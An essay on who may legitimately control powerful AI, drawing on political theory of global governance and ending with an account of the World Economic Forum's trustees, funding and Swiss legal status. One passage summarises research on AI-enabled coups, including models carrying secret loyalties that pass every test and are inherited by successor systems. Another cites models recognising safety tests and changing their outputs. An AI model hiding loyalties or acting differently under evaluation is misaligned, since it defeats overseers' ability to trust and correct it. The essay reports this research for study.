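# Who may use powerful AI on everyone's behalf: legitimacy, accountability and the World Economic Forum

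## The argument for putting powerful AI in good hands

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human intelligence, such as translating a contract or writing a program. A handful of companies build the most powerful systems, which affect people who had no part in making or choosing them. This raises the political question of who may use powerful AI on everyone's behalf. National governments, the United Nations and the companies themselves all have advocates. The World Economic Forum (the Forum), the Geneva-based foundation that runs the annual meeting in Davos, brings many of them together.

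People who fear what criminals or dictators might do with AI often argue that bad people will get the technology whatever anyone does, so good people should have more of it, and better versions.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument bluntly. In January 2024 TIME asked him what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that urge into an AI. He replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, the way police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open source AI (systems that anyone may download, run and alter). LeCun answered that American police mostly keep their legal monopoly even though a lot of people own very powerful weapons. Asked whether that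 was going well, he said he found guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. The analogy is an odd one for his argument, since the American case shows that a police force can coexist with wide access to weapons, but also that many people still get shot.

Dario Amodei applies the argument to states. He runs Anthropic, which, like OpenAI and Google, is a frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared a country with powerful AI, facing a rival even three years behind, to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He thinks this makes it more important that the most powerful nations are democracies, or at least have strong protections against repression by AI. He wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Arguing similarly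 that the United States must not lose its lead over China, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

As a set of premises, the argument looks roughly like this:

1. Some actor will have the strongest systems, whatever anybody else does.
2. People can identify the good actors in advance.
3. Good actors stay good once they hold the power.

The argument that good actors should get powerful AI first also rests on an unstated premise, that better AI beats worse AI. LeCun's police comparison depends on it too. When TIME's interviewer asked about cases where attack is easier than defence, LeCun cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He said it had found that the systems of the day gave no real help with bioweapons, though he allowed that future systems are "a different story". That evidence is now dated, and by 2026 Amodei was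 pointing to his own company's Claude Mythos Preview as proof of serious risks to computer security. He expected biological risks to follow, and he adds in a footnote that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. If he's right, good actors could have the best AI in the world and still fail to stop someone with a mediocre system and a pathogen.

### Whether anyone has to be ahead

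Somebody always has the strongest systems, but the argument requires a lead large and lasting enough to settle a conflict. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities such a lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a marginally better model would bring military domination, given how much also depends on manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. Amodei's example of marines and swordsmen illustrates a three-year gap but is not evidence that anyone will ever have one.

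Another objection, in UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, is that Amodei treats commercial competition as an external force when leaders like him choose it. This seems half right. No single leader can end the race, because it would continue if one company dropped out. Several leaders together might at least slow it, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now asks companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

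The bigger problem is that the premise is in tension with the rest of the argument. If a lead in AI is decisive, whoever has it can overpower everyone else, including the people who would want to stop them if they went wrong, so a great deal depends on their staying good. If a lead is modest and temporary, the leader is easier to restrain, but better AI also does less to hold off bad actors, and holding them off was the reason for wanting it.

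### Picking the good actors

LeCun says leading technology companies claim that only they are trustworthy enough to develop AI safely, an attitude he called "incredibly arrogant", according to The Decoder. His own position avoids the need to choose who should have AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he agreed with his host that people are fundamentally good and that open source AI therefore strengthens the good in them. By this reasoning, if everyone has the tools, the decent majority will stay ahead.

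LeCun has held to this since leaving Meta. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, he compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He worries that a few companies in the United States and China will control most of what people read and hear, because people increasingly get information through AI assistants. He is promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and firms would train a shared model. Each participant would keep its own data and exchange only parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

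But a good majority doesn't help much when one bad actor is enough to cause the harm. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent computer scientist, grants in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that releasing a model's weights (its learned parameters) shares power and speeds up safety research. But once the weights are out, he says, nobody can prevent bad actors from using them, because a user can delete the lines of code that impose safety conditions. LeCun's argument therefore answers the danger of a few people holding too much power better than it answers the danger of a lone attacker. Restricting access protects better against a lone attacker but worse against concentrated power, and it brings back the problem of choosing who gets access.

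Amodei chooses by type of government but also considers conduct, since his coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Beijing still does not accept this test. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's later proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to shut China out of governing AI. This account is second-hand, and such objections are to be expected from a rival. But if "good" means good in the eyes of everyone the decision affects, the views of China's population count too.

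Another objection concerns Anthropic's financial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a $30 trillion market. Amodei's concern may be genuine, but an outsider has no good way to tell, because a sincere leader and a calculating one would both publish an essay calling for caution.

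### Whether they stay good

Part of the case for trusting today's leaders is that they have behaved tolerably so far. LeCun once credited society for this, telling Axios that it has "a lot of checks and balances" that prevent evil from gaining infinite power (recounted in The Mary Sue's *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil*). But that explanation should make us nervous about AI, because if checks produced the good behaviour, we can infer little from it about what the same people would do without them.

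Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how AI could remove checks on power. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed the help of many people, such as soldiers willing to fire, officials willing to process the orders and engineers to keep the power on. Each of them can refuse, and the chance that many will refuse restrains leaders even in ordinary times. AI that can do these jobs removes the need for their cooperation.

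The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law requires. Someone inside an AI company might build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave lawfully in every test, enter government or military service, and later act for the insider. If AI systems design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. In each case, the group need not have been wicked when it took the lead. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument is based on how past seizures of power have worked, and it depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace the people who might refuse. It bears directly on the premise in the good-actor argument that good actors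 stay good, because the lead its proponents want those actors to have would also free them from their checks.

Amodei concedes much of this. He warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans are more likely to object to, and he suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in an earlier essay that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also criticises his own industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him ranking AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, partly because they could use their products to brainwash their customers. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also names the concentration of power in one person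 or company as a major danger.

The other side replies that refusing to choose is also a choice. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This argument has some merit, because if scrupulous people stay out, the danger of a coup remains and moves to places where courts and newspapers were already weak.

The reply gives scrupulous people a reason to build powerful AI, but it gives the rest of the world no reason to let them build it without supervision. It also doesn't help outsiders decide whom to back, since each company can say it about the next company and each government about its rivals. And it is compatible with the remedies that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, which include rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for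 more than one group. Checks take time, and Amodei admits that the size of the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. The reply therefore supports good actors building AI under checks, and Amodei ends up close to this position when he writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

### Three jobs in one phrase

People who want a "legitimate actor" to take charge of AI may have different jobs in mind. The actor could build and use the systems, make the rules for those who do, or convene builders and rule-makers, deciding whom to invite and what to put on the agenda.

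Different institutions hold the powers that go with these jobs. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that states retain formidable power over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, while a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A qualification for one job may be useless for another. Karpf's complaint would stand even if Anthropic's engineers were excellent builders, because he is asking whether a builder should set the rules for building. Amodei's own proposal partly separates these two jobs, since qualified third parties would test the strongest models and the government could block a release.

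The Forum, which Chesterman classes as a private sector body, claims the role of convener. It describes itself as the international organisation for public-private cooperation, and it neither trains frontier models nor passes laws. A World Economic Forum session on technology is a small example of its convening. The moderator asked LeCun, then at Meta, how to make sure "the AI we can build is the AI we want". The convener decides who that "we" includes during the meeting. Chesterman, reviewing a 600-page book on AI governance, counted more than 400 uses of "we" and complained that the word hides who holds power.

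### The basic terms

Legitimacy is an institution's right to make decisions that others should respect. It depends on justification rather than popularity, so a court that convicts a popular footballer still has a claim to his fans' respect. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an institution has this right. Surveys can measure this belief, but it can be mistaken, as when medieval subjects thought God had chosen their king.

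Authority is the power to decide for others, as a central bank does when it sets the interest rate. An economist has only influence, the power to shape what others decide, even if many central bankers read her column. A convener mostly has influence. It is harder to say how much justification influence requires than how much authority does, because people are formally free to ignore influence.

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A surgeon, for example, is accountable to a medical board that can summon her, rule against her and take away her licence. An organisation that only publishes an annual report about itself falls well short of this standard.

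Theorists have developed formal tests for different kinds of institutional legitimacy. Input legitimacy rests on who takes part, as when a village votes on its own bypass. Process legitimacy rests on how an institution decides, as when a judge hears both sides in open court and gives reasons. Output legitimacy rests on how good the results are, and most people accept an unelected lifeboat crew because it saves lives. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use a simpler division between procedure and outcome, and ask whether global AI rules are democratic and fair in both. The good-actor argument rests almost entirely on output legitimacy, based on results that nobody has seen yet.

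States govern a multilateral body under a treaty or resolution. For example, they agree the rules for international mail through the Universal Postal Union. In a multistakeholder body, companies, governments, experts and civil society groups (charities, unions, campaigners) govern together, and the convener has usually chosen them. For example, Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, has governments, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation on its board.

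Either kind of body can leave out much of the affected public. This public includes everyone whose life a decision changes, whether or not they had a part in it, such as farmers downstream of a new dam. The public affected by AI is very large. Tallberg and colleagues note that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe do most of the development, while the long-term consequences will be global.

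## How legitimacy and accountability can be tested

A national government can usually justify its right to decide by citing an election, or at least a constitution. International bodies have no electorate, yet many make rules that governments and citizens have to accept. Political theorists were working on this problem long before anyone proposed a global body for AI. They developed their tests of legitimacy on institutions such as the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and enforces trade rules.

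### A standard for global institutions

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a detailed standard for legitimacy. An institution meets it if its officials are justified in making rules and penalizing people who break them, and if the people subject to the rules have a reason to follow them that doesn't depend on approving of each one. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even the rules she finds pointless.

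Buchanan and Keohane deliberately ask for less than full justice. People disagree deeply about what justice requires, so they would never jointly support any institution if each held out for a perfectly just one. Holding out would also be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs working institutions.

Buchanan and Keohane reject a traditional view that a global body is legitimate if states created it by a proper treaty. They argue that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so those governments have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also let any tyranny veto a useful institution. A defender might say that the requirement protects weak countries from strong ones, but weak states already hold the majority in multilateral bodies and generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside them.

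Consent from democracies counts for more. Buchanan and Keohane would strongly presume a global institution illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support it. They don't require every democracy to agree. Switzerland only joined the UN in 2002, and a body that exists to restrain unjust wars wouldn't lose its standing because a democracy waging such a war objected.

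Even so, the support of democracies isn't enough to show that an institution is legitimate. A small democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO, because staying out would harm its economy, so its consent is not very voluntary. Voters choose a government, which sends delegates, who oversee the institution's officials, so voters have little influence over those officials. Many of the people an institution affects don't live in democracies. Since democracies also tend to be richer, an institution that answers only to them may neglect the world's poorest people.

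Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions don't exist for a world democracy in which everyone has an equal say over global institutions. No worldwide political structure could run it, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. There is also no global public whose members habitually discuss common problems with each other. Besides votes, democracy needs things such as a free press and institutions that can restrain officials. These objections are mostly about feasibility, so they would weaken if someone found a workable way to consult people across borders.

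Buchanan and Keohane propose three conditions on what an institution does, instead of a world vote. Minimal moral acceptability means it doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. Comparative benefit means it provides something people couldn't get otherwise, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive switching costs. Institutional integrity means its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.

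Buchanan and Keohane's main example of an integrity failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food during the sanctions of the 1990s. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and more than half of the companies in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane think the most damning charge is that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. A failure like this is also a bad sign for the future, because it suggests that the people in charge are untrustworthy or incompetent and that nobody inside can correct them.

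An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the conditions it meets and the better it meets them. One that lacked integrity might still deserve support if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse. But success at freeing trade wouldn't excuse human rights abuses.

These tests assume that outsiders can find out how an institution behaves, and insiders can make that difficult. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add openness as a requirement. If an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, outsiders should presume it illegitimate, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

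Besides publishing documents, an institution has to make sure the information reaches the people who judge it, in a form they can understand and without undue expense or effort. The information also has to be available to people who currently have no right to judge the institution but think they should. This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because an institution may report faithfully to its overseers while outsiders object that it has the wrong overseers. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to contest the terms of the institution's accountability, including who judges it and by what standards. Officials should give public reasons for their most important policies, and critics should get a timely chance to respond.

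They expect outside groups to do most of the monitoring and national legislatures to do most of the punishing. They admit that openness has drawbacks, since negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture. They still prefer a strong presumption of openness, because public debate can correct the harm from too much openness, but people can't respond to decisions they never hear about.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies that issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them. Keohane later adapted it, in a lecture, to situations that lack both a strong government and a democratic public. It also needs adapting for a convener such as the Forum, which issues no binding rules. A democracy has less reason to demand a right of consent over a meeting that it can ignore. The requirements of integrity and openness apply more easily, because a body that only convenes can still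 break its own rules or hide what it does.

### Who answers to whom

The World Bank has a long record of accountability, but mostly to its biggest donor countries. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, explain why people talk past each other about cases like this. Bank officials think they answer to supervisors and ultimately to states, while campaign groups answer to nobody. The campaigners call the Bank unaccountable because it doesn't answer to the poor people whose lives its policies change.

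The two sides disagree about who is entitled to judge. Under what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, it is the people who entrusted an institution with power, and under the participation model, it is the people the institution affects. A national election satisfies both models, because voters give a government its power and also live under its laws. Internationally, the people who grant power and the people affected by it are often different. For example, the US Treasury Secretary has considerable say over the World Bank, while a villager near a dam it finances has almost none.

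The delegation and participation models each have a weakness. Delegation is little help when nobody delegated any power, and Grant and Keohane point out that states, multinational companies and campaign groups all act internationally without authorisation from anyone remotely representative of the world's population. Participation needs some limit on who counts as affected. The decisions of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, affect anyone who buys petrol, but few people think every driver should help make them. AI makes both problems worse, because no public delegated power to the frontier companies and nearly everyone may feel the effects.

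Grant and Keohane identify seven ways in which powerful actors already have to answer for their conduct in world politics:

| Mechanism | Who judges | What the institution or official can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
| Supervisory | States that oversee an international body | Freedom to act, or the leader's job | The World Bank's executive board |
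| Fiscal | Funders | Part of the budget | Governments withholding UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, or liberty in a criminal case | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and customers | Sales, or cheap access to capital | Investors refusing to lend to governments in a financial crisis |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation and support | An independent body checking Greenpeace's claims about Shell |
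| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Damage to American standing after acting alone |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rely heavily on delegation. Market, peer and reputational accountability are forms of participation, though market investors are not a representative sample of the affected public. All seven work after the event, although the prospect of punishment can deter people beforehand. Impeachment, for example, holds an official to account for something already done. A presidential veto is instead a check, in Grant and Keohane's terms, because it stops a bill from becoming law.

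In their comparison of institutions, international bodies such as the World Bank, often criticized as unaccountable, are among the most accountable actors in world politics, because states supervise them closely and pay for them. Companies have to obey the law at home, but at the global level the pressure on them comes mostly from customers and the press. That pressure works best on firms with a brand to protect, such as Nike, which campaigners attacked in the late 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, whether or not it had broken any law. Shareholders don't make up for the lack of global oversight, since they have little reason to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense.

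Powerful democracies answer to their own voters and to hardly anyone else. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying legitimacy to its attack on Iraq, and failed. Campaign groups also have weak formal accountability. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that Shell's Brent Spar rig contained 5,000 tons of oil. Its campaign seriously harmed Shell before Greenpeace had to admit that the figure was a large overestimate. Any standard that relies on outside groups as monitors is therefore hard to apply, because someone has to check those groups too.

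*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a narrower definition of accountability, which requires information, debate, and judgment with possible consequences. The actor must explain itself to a forum, a particular person or body entitled to question it.

The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who can't fine an agency may still embarrass it into paying compensation, and an auditor can expose waste and leave parliament to act. When Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, the publicity alone badly damaged her career. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

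By this definition, transparency alone does not make an institution accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine what it publishes. Consultation is also insufficient, because it takes place before a decision and gives nobody the power to judge the decision afterwards. If an AI company publishes a safety report and invites comments on its next model, both steps are useful, but the company becomes accountable only if somebody can make it answer the comments and impose consequences if the answers are bad.

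Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism by which someone can hold them to account. Organisations that call themselves accountable often mean the virtue, which is the looser sense, and the case for leaving AI to good people also relies on it. But the head of a frontier AI company could have the virtue in abundance and face no mechanism.

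Grant and Keohane's reputational mechanism does not fit this narrower definition well, because it can rely on a diffuse public that has no right to question anyone. A company that loses customers after a scandal has been punished without having to explain itself to a particular forum. The narrower definition seems safer for powerful AI, because companies get bad publicity only for what journalists discover, and a company with few close competitors may not lose much business over it.

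### Whether good results are enough

Meeting all of Bovens's conditions does not guarantee that an institution will make good rules, and an unelected body can also make them. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, two political scientists at Stockholm University, want global AI rules to be good both in how they are made and in what they require. They and their co-authors take the same position in the research agenda by Tallberg and colleagues.

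Tallberg and colleagues start by arguing that rules on AI will affect which countries and companies gain power and money for years to come. International organisations are writing a large share of these rules. According to a Council of Europe inventory that Tallberg and colleagues cite, international organisations put in place 166 AI initiatives from 2015 to 2021, while national authorities put in place 154. Voters have less control over such organisations than over their own parliaments, and no single organisation is in charge.

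The argument is most convincing where people disagree about what a good result is. Official documents call for AI that is "trustworthy" or "human centered", and somebody has to decide what those words mean in practice. If a small group decided this alone, it couldn't cite its good results as proof that nobody else needed a say, because it would also have chosen how to measure them.

Failures of government software give a more practical reason. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which was meant to detect mistaken social security payments, produced 400,000 wrongful debts that the government later had to rescind. The Dutch government used an algorithm that led it to wrongly demand child benefits back from tens of thousands of families, pushing them into poverty, and it eventually resigned. People who receive a false demand are well placed to report the error, so it helps if officials have to listen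 to them. The Dutch government could also lose office over its treatment of these families, whereas people harmed by a foreign company's model have no such power over the company or its government.

The best reply draws on Buchanan and Keohane, who think global institutions are justified mainly because they deliver benefits nobody can get otherwise. Suppose an unelected body of experts could stop the release of a model that helps people make a pathogen. The people saved would be alive whatever procedure the body had followed, and insisting on a worldwide democratic mandate first might mean going without the protection indefinitely. The world's public never voted to let companies decide, so doing nothing has no such mandate either. Democratic procedures can also be unfair to outsiders, because elected governments favour their own citizens. Grant and Keohane add that the most inclusive international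 organisations are often the most divided.

This reply works against anyone who would wait for a world democracy before acting. It's a weaker argument for ignoring process altogether, because somebody has to know what the results are. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that tests can show that an AI system has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. A year without a disaster might mean that the experts did well or that they were lucky. Buchanan and Keohane similarly require openness because outsiders often can't observe results directly. Good results can justify letting a body act before anyone has built a fully democratic process for it, as long as outsiders can check those results and somebody can stop the body.

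### Rating AI governance from strong to failing

In an April 2026 preprint, Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, tried to turn tests like these into grades by judging six arrangements on six criteria. Legitimacy means that the arrangement offers public justifications that people subject to it could reasonably accept, and accountability means that it meets Bovens's three conditions. Corrigibility means that an outside authority can correct or halt the AI system. Non-domination means that affected people can effectively contest decisions. Subsidiarity means that decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them, and resilience means that the arrangement can survive the failure of one of its parts.

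These are Rost's grades, which describe the position in early 2026:

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US state courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
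| The EU's AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Frontier companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

He includes nuclear inspections because people often propose them as a model for AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but he doubts that AI has anything equivalent to count.

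Rost, for example, grades accountability for medical devices as "strong" on the basis of information, debate and judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. Rost cites the FDA's public summaries of its decisions and a database of harmful incidents as sources of information, which together let people outside the manufacturer learn how a device performs. He cites advisory committees, hearings in Congress and reporting duties that oblige manufacturers to explain themselves as means of debate. The FDA can act on its judgment by recalling a device, changing its label, withdrawing its authorisation or imposing civil penalties.

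Rost's scale reserves "strong" for cases where all three conditions operate and where there is also an independent forum and evidence that somebody has enforced the rules. He gives the FDA this grade because it is such a forum and manufacturers have had to recall authorised AI devices. He acknowledges that another rater might choose "adequate", on the grounds that the information condition is weaker once a device is on sale, when the FDA relies much more on manufacturers to report their own problems. He keeps "strong" because most contact between the FDA and manufacturers takes place before sale.

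Both raters could agree on every fact here and still give different grades, because they might weigh what happens after sale differently. They might also be thinking of different parties' accountability, since manufacturers answer to the FDA and the FDA answers to Congress. Rost's example uses evidence about both relationships, although an agency could be strict with manufacturers while Congress neglected to supervise the agency.

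The grades for corrigibility raise a similar doubt. Rost asks whether external mechanisms have the authority to correct or halt the system. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, gets "failing" because it can't block a release or demand changes. The companies' own commitments get the better grade of "strained" because companies can correct their own models, even though no institution can compel them to. Since the test is about external authority, both seem to deserve "failing", and Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably give the companies' arrangement that grade.

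He designed the framework and is the only person to have applied it in the paper, so he offers his findings as hypotheses for other raters to test. Excluding nuclear inspections, sentencing software received three "strained" or "failing" grades, medical devices one, the AI Act three, the British institute four and the voluntary commitments six. This pattern may arise because governance gets harder as AI becomes more capable, or because the most capable systems have the newest and weakest oversight. The FDA, which oversees medical devices, has been regulating since 1906. Six cases can't separate the two explanations.

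Rost's more useful finding is that openness may not be enough to make frontier models assessable. Forcing a company to disclose how its sentencing software works would largely solve the secrecy problem, because anyone with statistical training could assess the software. But Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their outputs, so an evaluator with full access might still misjudge what a model will do in use. Publishing more test results also doesn't provide independent assessment when the company sets the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

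### Five questions for each institution

Thirty-six grades are too many for comparing institutions as different as a foundation, a company and a state. Five simpler questions cover most of what the tests measure about control over an institution. They don't cover whether the institution does any good, which needs separate evidence in each case. The World Bank serves as an example, with answers mostly from Grant and Keohane.

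1. Who chose it? Governments created the Bank and delegated powers to it. A good answer names people who were entitled to make the choice, which a founder who appointed himself can't do.

2. Who pays? Governments fund the Bank, and the major financial powers control its executive board through weighted votes. Funders can demand reports and withhold money, but they can also use the money to steer.

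3. Who can see what it does? An inspection panel checks whether the Bank follows its own policies, and the Bank explains those policies to the public on its website. Outsiders need enough information to test such explanations for themselves.

4. Who can object? Campaign groups can talk to the Bank, while the people its projects affect have few formal ways to do so. An objection carries weight when officials are obliged to answer it.

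5. Who can remove it? This means taking away an institution's power or its leaders' jobs without needing their permission. At the Bank, senior officials who severely antagonise the US government have to resign, as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did. Poor borrowers have no comparable power, even though they may have more at stake.

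## Who governs the World Economic Forum and who pays for it

Klaus Schwab, for many years a professor in Geneva, founded the Forum in 1971 with his own money, whereas governments created the World Bank. He called it the European Management Forum, and it took its present name in 1987. By 2025 it had about 1,000 employees. According to the Austrian parliament's briefing *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026), the Forum is a private, non-profit foundation under Swiss law, based in Cologny, just outside Geneva.

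The World Economic Forum is a Swiss foundation, a sum of money tied to a purpose that the founder sets out in its statutes. According to the Federal Supervisory Authority for Foundations' *FSAF annual review*, a foundation has neither owners nor members. The Forum therefore has no group that can vote out its leaders, as shareholders can in a company or members can in a union. Switzerland introduced supervision of foundations in 1912 to make up for this. The Authority, a federal office, now oversees the Forum and some 5,500 other foundations.

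The supervisor's main task is to make sure that each foundation spends its assets on the purpose in its statutes. The Forum's purpose is to bring leaders from business, government, universities and wider society into a community that works to improve the state of the world. The supervisor could object if the Forum spent its assets on personal luxuries for its managers. But almost any conference would fit a purpose this broad, so the supervisor has little reason to question what the Forum discusses or whom it invites.

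### The agreement with Switzerland

The Forum is a foundation that Switzerland recognises as an "other international body", a category in Swiss law. This status is more modest than the Forum's description of itself as an international organisation, which suggests a body that states set up by treaty. The Swiss government granted the recognition in December 2014, and the two signed an agreement in Davos in January 2015. According to the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015), the purpose was to confirm the Forum's existing status as a foundation. The World Economic Forum (2015) announced the agreement as confirmation of its role as an "International Institution for Public-Private Cooperation".

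In the agreement, Switzerland's federal government guarantees the Forum's independence and its freedom to meet, take decisions and publish on Swiss soil (Conseil fédéral suisse, 2015). The Forum pays no direct federal tax, and its pension fund is largely free of cantonal and municipal taxes as well. It can move money freely in and out of the country, hire foreigners without meeting the usual admission conditions, and call on Swiss embassies for help.

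The agreement doesn't give the Forum immunity from lawsuits. Organisations founded by states usually have immunity from Swiss courts, and the authorities can't enter their buildings without consent. The Forum has neither protection, so Swissinfo's *Messy Schwab succession threatens WEF image* goes too far in comparing its legal status to that of the United Nations. Either side can end the agreement with six months' written notice. The Forum would then lose its privileges but remain a Swiss foundation.

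Switzerland is also the Forum's partner. In January 2020 its foreign minister and Schwab signed a second agreement, meant to tie the Forum more closely to Geneva's other international bodies. The website Infosperber accused the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) of concealing it. The FDFA replied in *Agreement between the FDFA and the World Economic Forum* (2020) that it had invited the press to the signing and that the minister had handed out copies. It added that the agreement allows Switzerland to use the Forum more effectively as a strategic platform. This gives the Swiss government some reason to be lenient with the Forum. The foundation supervisor belongs to a different ministry, home affairs, which reduces this conflict of interest, but both ministries are part of the same government.

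### Who chose the trustees

The Board of Trustees is the Forum's highest body, and a chief executive, now Alois Zwinggi, manages the organisation. The World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance* lists the trustees for 2024–2025. Leaving out Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former chairman of Nestlé who resigned in August 2025, it has 27 names:

| Main position | Trustees | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
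| Business | 15 | Larry Fink and Philipp Hildebrand (BlackRock), André Hoffmann (Roche), Marc Benioff (Salesforce), Julie Sweet (Accenture), Thomas Buberl (AXA), Mukesh Ambani (Reliance) and eight others |
| International bodies | 5 | The heads of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the WTO, the European Central Bank and CERN, the physics laboratory |
| National office or royalty | 3 | The president of Singapore, a Rwandan minister and the queen of Jordan |
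| Other | 4 | Al Gore, the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and the economists Heizo Takenaka and Zhu Min |

Gore could also count as business, since he chairs an investment firm. By August 2026 the board had 28 members, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026), so there has been at least one change. Nobody on the earlier list works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nobody on it represents a trade union or a campaign group either, although the Forum presents itself as a meeting place for civil society as well as business and government.

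Schwab chose every trustee, according to *The Rebecca-Plot* (Schütz, 2025), a magazine article that openly takes his side. Seats were tied to trustees' jobs, so José Manuel Barroso lost his after leaving the European Commission, and Jim Yong Kim lost his after leaving the World Bank. Schütz mentions only one exception, Brabeck-Letmathe. There may have been more, since the 2024–2025 list of trustees includes people with emeritus titles. But trustees who could lose their seats this way were badly placed to supervise the man who had chosen them, and even Schütz describes the board of earlier years as mostly decorative.

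The officials on the board make the Forum look more public than it is. Governments entrusted the head of the WTO with running the WTO, and she answers to them for that. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the delegation covers only her job at the WTO. Her seat on the board of the Forum, a private foundation in Cologny, came from Schwab.

Schwab also wrote a role for himself and his family into the statutes. Swissinfo quotes one provision requiring that he "or at least one member of his immediate family" sit on the board, and another that lets the founder designate his own successor. He left in 2025, after anonymous allegations that led to an investigation, and has promised in writing not to use his right to appoint a relative. Blick's *Trotz Millionen-Zahlung gibt WEF-Gründer Schwab keine Ruhe* reports that this promise expires at the end of 2026.

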